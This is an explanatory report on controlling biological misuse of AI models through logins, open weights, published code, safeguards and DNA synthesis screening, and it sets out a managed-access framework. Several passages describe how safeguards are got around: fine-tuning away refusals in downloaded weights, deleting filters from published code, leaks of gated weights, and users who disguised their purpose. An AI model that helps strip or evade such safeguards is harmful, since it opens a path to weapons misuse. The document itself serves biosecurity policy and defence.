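# User authentication, open weights and open-source code as separate controls on the biological misuse of AI models

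## The parts of an AI model and the biological misuse people fear

Some AI models answer questions about biology in plain language, and others predict or design proteins and genomes. Scientists use both kinds to look for drugs and develop vaccines. The same abilities could help someone cause disease on purpose, and since 2023 governments, AI companies and biosecurity researchers have argued about how to prevent that without losing the medical benefits. Much of the argument is about access, which developers control through three separate choices, called access levers: whether users must prove who they are (authentication), whether anyone may download the numbers the model learned in training (its weights), and whether the program code is public.

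People often confuse open weights with open source. Usually this happens when a model's weights are free to download and its developer or the press calls the model "open source". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of research on general-purpose AI, calls most such models "open-weight" instead, because their developers don't release the training code and data.

### Code, data and weights

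An AI model begins as code and data. The code is ordinary software. Training code carries out the learning, and inference code runs the finished model. Language models, the general-purpose models behind chatbots, learn mostly from text, much of it from the internet. Biological AI tools learn from biological data, such as protein or DNA sequences.

The code sets up a large network of simple calculating units. Each connection between two units has a number, called a weight, that sets how strongly one affects the other. The weights are arbitrary at first, so the network's output is nonsense. In each step of training, the training code gives the network an example with something missing, typically the next word of a sentence, and the network predicts the missing part. The code then measures the error and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. Training a large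 language model repeats this step for weeks or months, over billions or trillions of examples, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

Training produces the model's weights, a file of numbers that nobody writes by hand. Most of the money spent on a model goes into producing this file. The model's abilities are stored there, so the code without the weights gives only an untrained model.

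Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on new data, and it needs far less computing power than the original training. Developers use it to turn a raw text predictor into a helpful assistant and to teach the assistant to decline certain requests. Anyone who has the weights can also fine-tune the model, for helpful or harmful purposes.

Most people have only hosted access, which means that the model runs on the developer's computers and the user sends it requests through a chat page or an API (application programming interface), the channel that other programs use. In a typical request, the user's text goes to the developer's computers, along with the account details if the service requires a login. A separate program may scan the text for signs of danger and block it. If the text passes, the inference code runs it through the weights and produces a reply, which a second program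 may scan before the user sees it. The developer can keep a record of the whole exchange. Because the weights stay on the developer's computers, the developer can quickly tighten a filter or close an account.

### Helping novices and extending experts

Public worry about AI and biology began with chatbots. In *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, Halstead argued in 2024 that this left out half the problem. The fear about language models is that a novice could ask them for explanations, have mistakes corrected, and so do something that only trained people could do before. The fear about biological AI tools is that experts might use them to extend what is scientifically possible and carry out a worse attack than they could today, though few novices could operate such tools.

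Language models seem to help novices much more with computer-based tasks than with laboratory work. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) cites a study in which novices with language models were about four times as accurate on computer-based tasks as novices with only the internet. That advantage nearly disappeared in a laboratory trial by the nonprofit Active Site, which gave 153 novices five tasks and either a language model from mid-2025 or the internet without one. Only 5 to 7 percent of either group completed the three core tasks, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, and participants often named YouTube as their most useful resource. The group with the language model got somewhat further through the intermediate steps.

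That trial is the best direct evidence on hands-on work, but so few people finished in either group that it could easily have missed a moderate effect, and the models it tested are now well over a year old. Chan and colleagues also cite a later analysis which argues that the hands-on barrier is lower than most people assume. Weapons treaties and national security law prevent anyone from running the experiment that would settle the matter, so researchers use harmless stand-in tasks. One study of such tasks found that models without safeguards helped substantially, while earlier, smaller studies had found little or no help. All these studies compare the model with the internet alone because what matters is the marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what people could already do without it.

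A more basic reason to doubt the novice story is that lack of skill may never have been what held people back. American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in the biological and biomedical sciences every year, yet biological attacks remain extremely rare. But fewer than a couple of dozen attacks are on record, as a researcher at Georgetown University told Transformer, and that is too few to show whether the limit has been knowledge, materials or lack of interest. Most of the biosecurity experts in the same article worried more about sophisticated actors than about novices.

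Evidence on the expert side is thinner still, partly because the tests themselves could be dangerous. A tester can check whether a chatbot gives away dangerous knowledge by comparing its answers with what specialists already know. Testing a design tool in the same way could produce dangerous knowledge that nobody had before, and checking whether a design works could mean building it. The public evidence is suggestive. Researchers have used a biological AI tool to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and some of those viruses worked. Chan and colleagues note that no published study has gone from AI design to a tested new human pathogen, and that producing a new sequence is far short of producing a dangerous one.

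A handful of large companies make the leading language models. Biological tools are comparatively cheap to build, and research groups all over the world build them. Chan and colleagues cite a count of 1,107 in 76 countries. Many of those groups follow a tradition of open science, in which publishing the tool is part of publishing the result.

### Why coding agents blur the line

The division between novices with chatbots and experts with design tools was based on the tools being hard to use, and they are. In the Transformer article, the reporter, who has a doctorate in neuroscience, looked up a protein in the public database of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's structure predictor, and could make little of the results. A user has to know which tool suits the problem, format the input correctly, often write some code, and interpret output that is not in ordinary language.

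A coding agent, a language model that writes and runs programs over many steps with little human help, can do much of this work. Halstead described this in 2024 as a future possibility. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested seven agents and found that they could begin to choose and operate such tools. This is some way short of completing a design project, and the study calls for targeted tests of whether agents can do the design work itself. Even so, the difficulty of using the software is now less of a barrier to misuse than it was.

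Agents may also help experts. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools*, a July 2026 brief from an association of AI companies, keeps the distinction between lowering barriers and raising the ceiling of harm, but suggests that agents could do both. An agent that runs several tools in sequence saves a specialist time and may make previously too laborious projects feasible. It may also approximate a restricted tool from published papers and public software, which matters for any policy that relies on restricting one particular tool.

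Agents are much better at planning than at bench work. *AI Scientist Agents and Biosecurity*, a 2026 position paper, argues that they therefore lower barriers more for some people than for others. Someone working alone in a kitchen gets a good plan but still has to carry it out by hand, while a well-funded group can have the agent run automated equipment. The paper argues that policymakers should worry first about well-funded groups that combine agents with such equipment. This seems the more careful reading of the present evidence, though it depends on how long agents remain weak at bench work.

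### Safeguards, and who has to hold the model

A safeguard is any measure meant to stop harmful use. Four kinds come up again and again, and they differ in where they sit.

Refusals and the effects of data exclusion are both in a model's weights, so anyone who downloads the model gets them too. Developers produce refusals by fine-tuning the model to decline certain requests, such as a request for help with a weapon. In data exclusion, they remove hazardous material before training so that the model never learns from it. Refusal training changes how the model responds but leaves what it has learned largely intact, and people who have the weights can remove the refusals. Excluded data is harder to put back, although researchers have shown that this safeguard can also be partly undone.

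Request filters and monitoring are part of the service around the model, not the weights. A filter is the scanning program described above. Monitoring means checking behaviour over time, such as an account that keeps probing the same sensitive subject. Both work only while requests pass through computers controlled by the developer or a company working with it, so a person who runs a downloaded copy on their own computer can leave them out. The same is true of authentication and of managed access, which restricts a riskier model to users who meet stated criteria.

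None of these safeguards is dependable alone. People still get past refusals and filters, and filters strict enough to catch most misuse also block legitimate scientists. Developers therefore combine safeguards so that a request that gets past one may be stopped by another. Releasing the weights removes the safeguards that operate outside the model and leaves those built into the weights.

Biological AI tools often have few safeguards to combine. A survey of 375 tools, cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, found that only 3 percent had any. The reasons are partly technical. A request to a chatbot usually contains some clue to its purpose, but a request to a design tool may contain only a sequence and a target property. Developers also have no settled way to say which outputs are dangerous. The Frontier Model Forum's July 2025 taxonomy of safeguards described refusals and monitoring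 as common for language models but only theoretical for biological tools. It found data exclusion increasingly common for biological tools, and access restrictions already widespread.

### From a computer file to a physical organism

Even if every safeguard fails and a user obtains harmful output, that output is only text or a sequence. Turning it into a threat takes equipment, legally controlled materials, and procedures that people normally learn by working beside someone who already knows them. AI-generated designs also often don't work as intended, so someone has to make and test many of them. Automated laboratories are reducing some of these obstacles, but robots cannot yet carry out the more complex procedures from start to finish.

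DNA synthesis is an unusually easy step on this path to monitor. Biologists commonly order DNA from companies that make it to a specified sequence, and some laboratories now own benchtop machines that can make it. In DNA synthesis screening, the manufacturer compares each order with databases of hazardous sequences and verifies that the customer is who they claim to be and has a legitimate use for the material. Chan and colleagues treat synthesis as the natural place for a safeguard because it is where a digital design becomes a physical molecule, whatever software produced the design.

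Screening was voluntary for most of its history, and some companies did not do it. In the United States, a 2023 executive order would have tied federal research money to screening, but a new administration withdrew the order and then missed its own deadline for a replacement. The replacement, issued on 5 November 2026, requires federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA and benchtop machines from approved suppliers that check both customers and orders. The requirements take effect in stages over 340 days. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by the journal *Science*, reports that American biosecurity researchers welcomed the policy and listed its gaps. It does not cover privately funded buyers, other countries or benchtop machines already in use, and the agency in charge may not have the money to enforce it.

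Closing the first of those gaps would take a law. The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), a January bill that went to committee, would have the Commerce Department write regulations on synthesis security, and NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* urges Congress to act. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, describes parallel efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand, and expects some foreign suppliers to adopt screening to keep American customers. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), writing for a biosecurity funder in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, set a goal of having more than 80 percent of providers screen both orders and customers by 2030.

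AI also makes screening harder. Screening software has relied heavily on resemblance to known hazards, and AI design tools can produce sequences that resemble them less. Upgraded software catches some of these sequences, and the tools and the software will probably keep overtaking each other.

A DNA manufacturer can screen an order without knowing whether the customer used a hosted chatbot, a downloaded model or a textbook. Digital protections depend much more than this screening does on the developer's decisions about accounts, weights and code.

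## What a login, downloadable weights and published code each allow

Developers decide separately whether to require a login, release a model's weights and publish its code. *Biosecurity Statements Repository* (Shiying. H and ptnhean, 2025) catalogues biological AI tools and has a separate tag for each of these choices. "Authentication" means the developer verifies a user's identity before granting access. "Open weights" means anyone can download and use the model's weights, also called parameters. "Open source" means anyone can read and modify the model's code. A tool can carry one, two or all three tags.

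Developers can choose separately whether to require a login, release the weights and publish the code. This gives eight combinations, and developers have reasons to pick most of them. A company might publish its code so that other scientists can check the method, but keep the weights private and require a login on its website. Another might release the weights and still require a login on its own site, because running the model for visitors costs money and it wants to bill them or limit their use. Someone could also post the weights without the code, though they would be of little use until somebody wrote a program that matched the network's structure.

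One choice does not decide another, but their effects depend heavily on each other. Once anyone can download the weights, a login on the developer's website no longer keeps a determined person away from the model. Published code saves an outsider a lot of work if the weights and training data are also available, but gives them little to run if both are secret.

Developers can authenticate people every time they use a model on a hosted service, or once before a download, after which the person has the file. Some developers do both for the same tool. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), a paper for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), gives the example of AlphaFold 3, which anyone can use online but only academic and other noncommercial users can download.

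### What people mean by "open source"

The term "open source" comes from ordinary software, where it means code that anyone may read, change and share under a public licence. A word processor is almost entirely code, so anyone who has the code has the word processor. Most of the value of an AI model is in its weights, and people disagree about how much besides the weights must be public for a model to count as open source.

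The catalogue by Shiying. H and ptnhean uses "open source" in the software sense, which concerns only the code. Carter and Butchello report a much stricter usage among life scientists, who call a model fully "open source" if its code, training data and weights are all public. "Fully open" is a clearer name for such a model.

The Open Source Initiative, the nonprofit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published a definition for AI in October 2024 that falls between these two. It requires the weights and the complete code for training and running the model. For the training data, it requires only a description detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Some free-software advocates thought this too lenient. The definition also requires that anyone be able to use the system for any purpose without asking permission.

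Other writers treat openness as a matter of degree. *Towards Responsible Governing AI Proliferation* (2024) counts a model as more open source when more of its components, such as fine-tuning data and evaluation software, are freely available. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes a range of releases from fully closed to fully open, and some steps in that range differ only in their legal terms. The developers of the language models BLOOM and GPT-NeoX both published weights, data and code, but BLOOM's licence restricts how people may use it. In *Beyond the Binary* (2025), Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel also reject a simple division into open and closed.

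The same tool can be open source under one of these definitions and not under another. If a laboratory publishes only its code, the tool counts as open source in the catalogue but not under the other two definitions. If the laboratory also releases the weights, and describes its data carefully without releasing the data, the tool can meet the Open Source Initiative's definition but not Carter and Butchello's. If it releases everything under a licence that forbids weapons work, the tool does not meet the Open Source Initiative's definition, which requires that users be free to use it for any purpose. Such a licence gives the developer grounds to sue, but it is unlikely to stop someone who is already planning a serious crime. For questions about misuse, it is therefore safer to ask which parts of a tool are public and who can get them than whether the tool is open source.

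### One tool released in five ways

Suppose a university group has trained a model called Heron. A user enters the sequences of two proteins, and Heron predicts whether they will bind. As safeguards, the group left some hazardous sequences out of the training data, which affects the weights, and wrote a filter that rejects certain requests before they reach the model.

In the first release, the group puts Heron on an open website, where anyone can paste in two sequences and read the prediction. Every request passes through the group's computers, so the group can record it and the filter always runs. But the group doesn't know who is asking. If it blocks a visitor whose requests look worrying, the same person can come back from another connection.

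The second release uses the same computers and the same model, but people need a verified account. The group can therefore link a user's requests over time, write to a user to ask about a project, and close one account without affecting the others. Carter and Butchello note that even simple monitoring, such as counting a user's queries, can flag unusual use. Some of the people they interviewed added that basic checks make it harder for automated programs, including language models, to use a tool unnoticed. Running the accounts takes staff time, and some legitimate users will give up at the registration page.

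In the third release, the group publishes only the code. An outsider who downloads it gets an untrained model and must find suitable data to train it. Carter and Butchello point out that the code alone may still be enough for a journal's reviewers to judge the method. Anyone can delete the filter if it is part of the published code.

The fourth release adds the weights, free for anyone to download. People can now run Heron on their own computers, and the group can see at most how many times the weights were downloaded. A laboratory that studies one family of proteins can fine-tune Heron on its own measurements and get better predictions. Someone else can remove the filter. The model still lacks the data left out of its training, at least until somebody trains it further. If the group finds a serious problem a month later, deleting the file from its own page won't remove the copies people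 have already downloaded.

In the fifth release, the group sends the weights only to people who apply, after checking who they are and having them sign a licence. Technically, they can do everything that people could do in the fourth release, but the group knows their names and they have promised not to share the file or remove the safeguards. Most scientists would risk their job and reputation by breaking that promise.

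| Release | Can an outsider run it? | Run it unobserved? | Change it? | Strip its safeguards? | Pass it on? | Can the developer withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open website | Yes | No, but can stay anonymous | No | No | No, only its results | Yes |
| Hosted access with verified accounts | Yes, if verified | No | No, unless the service offers fine-tuning | No | No, short of lending the account | Yes, for one user or for everyone |
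| Code only | Only after training it | Yes, once trained | Yes, the code | Yes, those in the code | Yes, the code | No, not the code |
| Code with weights for anyone | Yes | Yes | Yes | Often | Yes | No |
| Weights on request after verification | Yes, if approved | Yes | Yes | Often, though the licence can forbid it | Yes, though the licence can forbid it | Only from future applicants |

Hosting the tool on a website with a login is closer to hosting it without one than to offering it for download. A login gives the group more information about its users, but releasing the weights leaves it less able to restrict them. Carter and Butchello therefore accept lighter checks for hosted access than for a download of the same tool.

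The entry "Often" in the safeguards column covers a good deal of variation. Besides filters, Carter and Butchello list watermarks, which mark a model's output so others can recognise it, and systems that record how people use the model. They warn that people who hold the full model can remove such guardrails. Gaps in the training data are harder for those people to undo.

### Cases that strain the definitions

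If one of the approved applicants posts Heron's weights on a public site, the group can ask websites to take the file down and can sue the person who leaked it, because its licence still forbids copying. But for anyone who finds the file, Heron is then an open-weight model, even though the group chose managed access. A similar leak happened in 2023, when Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA language model to approved researchers and copies were circulating in public within about a week.

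A developer can reduce the chance of a leak but can't reverse one. For riskier tools, Carter and Butchello recommend a licence that bans further sharing and requires a real signature rather than a click. As a technical alternative, they suggest letting approved users work with the weights inside a protected computer system that blocks export of the file. This is a form of hosted access, even though users can reach the weights, because the developer can still end that access.

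Some hosted services let users fine-tune a model. Users send in their own data, train a private version of the model on it, and run that version on the developer's computers. The weights stay closed because nobody outside can download either version. The developer can inspect the data before training and delete the new version afterwards, which it could not do if the model were on someone else's machine. However, fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals wherever it takes place, so the developer has to monitor what users train the model to do as well as what they ask it. Carter and Butchello call for guardrails and monitoring at the fine-tuning step, and they regard many such methods as underdeveloped.

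Publishing the code together with all the training data is the hardest case to classify. The model isn't open-weight, because the weights stay private, but a competent person with enough computing power can use the code and data to train a model that performs equally well. Carter and Butchello still consider withholding the weights a workable way to limit access when the computing is too expensive for most people. They add that if the data are private, controlling access to the data can also limit access to the model.

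The protection that training costs provide depends on the model. Almost no one can afford to retrain a leading language model, but most biological AI tools are far smaller. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* surveys recent models and reports training runs ranging from about a day on a single chip to several million dollars. Zakaria (2026), in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, a RAND Europe presentation, also notes that developers can build many of these tools with modest computing power and public data. Publishing the code and data for the cheapest models is almost the same as publishing their weights. When training is expensive, only well-funded groups can produce a working model from the code and data, and some biosecurity researchers worry about those groups most.

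### Why open tools can be hard to use

Even if the university group publishes everything, most people won't be able to do much with Heron, because using it takes specialist skills and a suitable computer. For this reason, Carter and Butchello distinguish a model's openness from its accessibility to users. A hosted version can be less open but more accessible, because the developer supplies the computing power and can build a page that a biologist who doesn't program can use. Their interviewees pointed to Galaxy, a platform that lets scientists run bioinformatics software online.

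A convenient website has mixed effects on biosecurity. It lets in unskilled people who couldn't have used a code repository, but their requests pass through the developer's computers. Fewer people can use a downloadable model, but the developer can't see any of them. The difficulty of the software has therefore served as an unintended access control on open tools, and coding agents are weakening it.

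A RAND study by Lee and colleagues, published in June 2026, tested seven language models working as agents. Four were closed-weight models, which people can use only through their developers' services, and three were open-weight.

The first part was a quiz about choosing tools. Lee and colleagues wrote 61 questions and asked each one in two forms, once with a list of 53 tools and once without. The agents could search the web, and each answered everything three times. For 32 of the questions, they only had to name the tool that performs a certain function. Six of the seven models got more than 80 percent of these right with the list, and all seven did slightly worse without it. The open-weight models did about as well as the closed-weight ones.

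Every model did worse on the other 29 questions, which described a design goal that carried some risk. Part of the drop came from models declining to answer, but models that answered nearly everything also scored lower. The researchers caution that these questions may have been harder. The drop is therefore weak evidence that agents struggle to match a tool to a realistic project.

In the second part, the agents had to operate two biological AI tools. Each agent received a tool's code and a small demonstration task to finish without human help. The agents that accepted the tasks could generally work the tools, but most failed some of the time. Many failures came from a single mistake, such as mishandling a data file. Lee and colleagues think a diligent person working alongside the agent could have caught many of these mistakes, even without knowing the tool beforehand. More biological detail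 in the instructions did not reliably help, so an expert user would not necessarily have got better results.

The tasks covered only the start of a design project. The researchers did not check whether any of the proteins the agents designed would work, and they left out the step of picking the promising candidates out of many.

Lee and colleagues count a request as declined if the model refused it or a separate filter blocked it. In the quiz, closed-weight models often declined questions that described a risky goal, while open-weight models did so much less often. In the operating tasks, two of the four closed-weight models declined most requests involving one of the tools, so the study shows little about how well they could have used it. The researchers think declining would probably keep some models from being useful for choosing tools, but they also call it a brittle defence that a malicious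 user could likely get around.

SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports a similar gap in a larger comparison of 52 models from ten developers. The models refused anywhere from fewer than a tenth to almost all of the dangerous biology questions, and no open-weight model refused as many as half. Many of the models that seldom refused were old or small, which accounts for some of the spread, but no open-weight model of any age came close to the highest refusal rates.

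Together the two studies suggest that refusals by closed-weight models do less than one might expect to keep open tools hard to use. In the RAND quiz, open-weight models scored about as well on knowledge of the tools and refused far less often. A developer who publishes a biological AI tool assuming that only specialists can run it is relying on a weakening safeguard, because other companies' products are making such tools easier to use.

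### How developers release biological tools in practice

The Global Risk Index for AI-Enabled Biological Tools looks at both what tools can do and how easily people can get them. RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, published it in September 2025. Its researchers searched for tools in eight categories, from protein engineering to automated experiments. The count of 1,107 tools that Chan and colleagues cite comes from this search, though Zakaria gives 1,131. The researchers then assessed 57 of the most advanced tools in detail. These came from 24 countries, and more than half had appeared in the 18 months before the research.

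RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* rated 13 of the 57 tools "Red", meaning of high concern, and 15 "Amber", meaning they should be reviewed case by case. The remaining 29, about half, needed no immediate action. The researchers had deliberately picked advanced tools, so the share of high-concern tools among all 1,100 is probably much lower.

Most of the assessed tools were open to some degree. According to Chan and colleagues, 82.5 percent had at least one open-source component, and 61.5 percent of the potentially dangerous tools (eight of the 13 rated Red) were fully open source. One tool more or fewer would change the second figure by nearly eight percentage points, so it is less exact than the decimal makes it look. Zakaria's presentation gives a consistent figure of "over 60%" for the Red tools, but it calls them "open source" rather than "fully open source",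 and the two terms can describe quite different releases.

Chan and colleagues report that the index showed no correlation between a tool's potential for misuse and how accessible it was. It therefore doesn't support the conclusion that developers publish their most dangerous tools especially freely. Lee and colleagues explain that tools were rated high priority partly for their availability, along with their maturity and potential for misuse, so some of the top group's openness may come from the scoring. It is still worrying that developers do not seem to have held back the riskier tools any more than the others, although a sample of 57 could easily miss a weak tendency to do so.

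Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, has surveyed many more tools in less depth. *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage*, by Villalobos and Atanasov, reports that Epoch AI's 2025 survey covered more than 360 models and that fewer than 3 percent had any safeguard. It adds that the most capable models tended to have more safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a closely matching figure of 3 percent for 375 tools.

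The newer Epoch AI survey covers 1,196 models, nearly all released since September 2024, and shows that developers often release some parts of a model without the others. In overlapping groups, about 58 percent of the models have public code for running them, 28 percent have public training code, 46 percent have public training data, and 23 percent have public weights, while 3.8 percent can be used only through a hosted API. Public code for running a model is about two and a half times as common as public weights, so many tools described as open source would give an outsider the code but no trained model. Where the training code and data are also public, the outsider could train one.

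The percentages are approximate. A language model extracted most of the database from the scientific papers, and Epoch AI's staff reviewed only 72 of the more prominent models in full. The survey may have missed weights that a laboratory posted later and never mentioned in its paper. Tools that companies build for themselves and never publish are mostly absent.

Epoch AI's staff checked by hand every model listed as having safeguards, so the figures on safeguards are more reliable. Overall, 3.2 percent of the models have them, including 95 percent of leading language models but only 1.4 percent of all the others, or fewer than 20 models. Nearly all the language models with safeguards use filters while running, and 62 percent restrict access. Of the biology-specific models with safeguards, only 6 percent use such filters, while 65 percent rely on further training after the main run and 35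 percent on removing dangerous sequences from the training data.

This pattern fits how the two groups release their work, because a university laboratory that publishes a model alongside a paper often has no hosted service where it could run a filter. Epoch AI did not test how well any of the safeguards work.

A tool without safeguards isn't necessarily dangerous. Carter and Butchello stress that many biological AI tools add little to the risk, and even among the advanced tools in the Global Risk Index, about half needed no immediate action. It would be more useful to know how many of the 13 high-concern tools have safeguards that still work after a download. The public can't work that out from Epoch AI's database, because Epoch AI removes the safeguard details from the public version and shares them only with people who can show a legitimate interest. RAND plans to do something similar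 with a continuously updated successor to the index, publishing summaries and sharing the detailed assessments with trusted governments.

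## How developers check who is using a biological AI model

Authentication can range from sending a new user an automatic email to phoning their head of department. A developer who requires accounts therefore has to decide what to verify: that a real person is behind the account, who that person is, which institution vouches for them, or what they want the model for. Each check requires different evidence and leaves different gaps.

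### What each check can rule out

The cheapest method is to check that the user is a real person. The developer sends a code to an email address or phone number, and the user types it in. This stops crude automated programs and slows down anyone who wants hundreds of accounts. The developer doesn't learn who owns the email address or phone number, and a real person who has passed the check can hand the account to a coding agent.

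A passport check or a video call ties an account to a name. The developer can then ban a person instead of an account, and investigators have a name to start from if someone misuses the model. The check may deter people who fear being identified. But most people with bad intentions have valid passports too, and users can lend or sell an account after passing the check.

Confirming an applicant's institution adds some oversight, because a university or company usually has supervisors, safety rules and a reputation to protect, and the developer can call it. But the employer may not know what an employee is typing into a model. The check is also weak against the best-equipped adversaries, because a laboratory in a government's secret weapons programme can have a respectable name and a website. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, an August 2026 post by the AI developer Anthropic, cites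 an American intelligence assessment that several states probably run biological and chemical weapons programmes.

Developers would most like to know an applicant's purpose, but it is the hardest thing to establish. A reviewer can use a grant or project plan to judge whether the request makes sense for the applicant, and the developer can later compare it with how the applicant uses the model. But applicants can lie or change their minds after approval, and in biology a harmful plan can look much like an honest one. Anthropic gives the example of live vaccines, whose makers have to grow the pathogen that the vaccine protects against.

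Anthropic cut off a group of researchers whose activity looked close to weapons work, according to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*, which relays a New York Times report. The researchers had got around geographic restrictions and disguised the purpose of their research. Anthropic doesn't know whether they meant harm, and their being researchers didn't settle that question. The company acted on how they had behaved while using the model.

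### Checks that biologists already face

Biologists have dealt with such checks for years, often for reasons unrelated to weapons. UK Biobank, which holds genetic and health data from volunteers in Britain, has an access committee that oversees applications and admits only "bona fide researchers". The main concern is the volunteers' privacy. Carter and Butchello note that experts have recommended similar controls on AI models trained on human genomes.

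GISAID, a database of virus genomes, has a lighter procedure in which users register with an institutional email address and agree to terms of use. Its managers learn each user's name and affiliation, but little about what the user plans to do.

When a customer orders a harmless sequence, companies that make DNA typically confirm that the customer belongs to an institution. If the sequence resembles part of a pathogen or toxin, they look more closely at the customer and the project. They often also ask for documents showing that the institution is legitimate, and for a signed approval from its biosafety officer, the employee responsible for the safe handling of biological material.

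A DNA company can also review its customers again with each order, including a long-standing customer who suddenly asks for something alarming. When a database lets approved users download its records, its managers check each person once and then see little of what happens to the data. A developer that hosts its model can keep checking users as the DNA company does, but one that sends the weights to approved applicants is mostly limited to the initial check.

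One of Carter and Butchello's interviewees described a biological AI tool as a condensed form of its training data. On that view, it makes little sense to require people to register for access to sensitive sequences and then let anyone download a model trained on them. The comparison is loose, because a model doesn't store its data record by record, but it can make the patterns in the data easier to use.

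Some recent access rules do have biosecurity as their main purpose. Microsoft and the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a nonprofit, set up tiered access to the data and tools from a 2025 study of weaknesses in DNA synthesis screening, because someone could use them to evade the screening. An American national laboratory that Carter and Butchello interviewed goes much further and lets no outsiders use its detailed model of how epidemics would spread in the United States. When a federal agency asks about a scenario, the laboratory's staff run it and brief the agency on the results.

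### The NTI framework's four risk levels

In their January 2026 paper for NTI, Carter and Butchello build on these practices to propose a general framework for biological AI tools. They interviewed experts, including people who had set up or considered managed access, and then tested a draft at a workshop. A developer using the framework first rates the tool's risk, decides whether to offer hosted access or the full model (code, data and weights), and then looks up what users must show.

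The rating begins with how far someone could misuse the tool. To help assess this, Carter and Butchello list misuse scenarios for eight types of tool, adapted from the Global Risk Index. A tool may deserve a higher rating if its developers used new laboratory data to train or validate it, if it can produce working designs very unlike anything in nature, or if it works across many kinds of organism.

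| Risk level | Example of a tool | Who may use it through hosted access | Who may have the full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | General model of protein or genome sequences, without laboratory validation | Anyone | Identifiable people with a relevant affiliation |
| 3, medium | Designs variants of one virus that gene therapies use as a carrier, and is unlikely to work for others | Identifiable people with a relevant affiliation | The same, with firmer proof of identity, a place in the scientific community and a reason for access |
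| 4, high | Trained on genomes of high-risk pathogens and validated with new laboratory data | People with firmer proof of identity, a place in the scientific community and a reason for access | The same, with a specific project that needs the tool |

Heron, the imaginary protein-binding predictor from the earlier comparison of releases, closely matches the level 1 example. Its makers could publish everything.

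These ratings are rough. A full assessment needs people who know how weapons programmes work and where they get stuck, and many developers lack both the contacts and the money to bring them in. Carter and Butchello offer their guidance as a starting point because no settled method exists. Two careful laboratories could therefore rate the same tool differently. A rating can also go out of date. The general sequence model in the table is rated low partly because it lacks laboratory validation. If another group later showed that its designs work, the model might belong at a higher level, but people who had already downloaded it would still have it.

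Developers require more evidence at higher levels. To establish that someone is identifiable and has a relevant affiliation, the developer automatically checks an email address or phone number, then looks for a link to a suitable institution or group. An institutional email address is the simplest proof. Membership of a relevant group or a reasonable explanation can also count, and if the developer doesn't know the institution, its website may help.

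When applicants must also have a reason for access, the developer checks their identity more strictly, through a phone or video call or a government-issued document. Applicants then show that they belong to the scientific community, for example through publications, conference talks or an ORCID record (a researcher's public identifier and profile). They should also have completed a training course on preventing misuse, if one exists. To confirm a specific project, the developer can look at grant documents, check that the institution supports or oversees the work, or speak to a colleague who knows the plans.

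Carter and Butchello describe one group as users "with a reason to access the tool", but most of the evidence they suggest for this group is about the person rather than the reason. The developer asks for an explanation mainly when the other evidence falls short. The framework calls for documents about the work itself only when someone wants the full version of a level 4 tool. Nobody has to document a project to use a hosted tool, however risky the tool is.

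When an order looks risky, DNA companies often ask for more than even the framework's strictest checks require. Carter and Butchello accept the difference because a software tool provides no physical material. They add that a tool connected to laboratory robots may need extra oversight.

### Why hosted access gets lighter checks

Above level 1, hosted access to a tool has the same requirements as downloading a tool one level lower. This is because a host can still detect misuse after granting access, while a developer who lets someone download the full model can rely only on the initial check and the licence.

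Fairness is another reason. Hosted tools are easier to use, so Carter and Butchello see them as an important way to widen access as well as restrict it.

The lighter checks make sense only if someone monitors the service. Carter and Butchello make them conditional on "appropriate oversight", though the methods for it are still immature. A university group that puts a tool online and never looks at the logs has given up the stricter entry check for little in return. Level 2 tools are also vulnerable because anyone may use the hosted version anonymously. Carter and Butchello suggest extra verification for heavy users, which would help, though a patient user could stay below the threshold.

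### A postdoc at a small institute

Marta is an imaginary postdoc at a vaccine institute with fifteen staff. The institute has a plain website but no email system of its own, so she uses a commercial email address. She wants to use four tools, one at each risk level.

The level 1 tool takes her a few minutes. She downloads it, and nobody asks who she is.

She can also use the hosted version of the level 2 tool without any checks, but the host doesn't offer fine-tuning. She wants to fine-tune the tool on her own measurements, so she applies for the full model. The automatic check confirms that her email address works but finds no institution named in it. If the developer relies on software alone, her application stops there, whereas a member of staff could look at the institute's website and accept her explanation. One of Carter and Butchello's interviewees wanted a person to make these decisions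 instead of an automatic system. Several warned that the usual signs of legitimacy favour scientists at rich, established institutions over those at newer or poorer ones, particularly in the Global South.

Once her affiliation is confirmed, Marta can use the hosted version of the level 3 tool. To download it, she joins a video call, shows her passport and points to her two published papers. She also signs a licence that forbids sharing, so a colleague who wants the model has to apply separately. She could have shared the level 2 model with that colleague if he was also an identifiable, legitimate user. Some scientists would hesitate to show a passport. One interviewee said that researchers may fear their interests will make them a target for funding cuts or intimidation.

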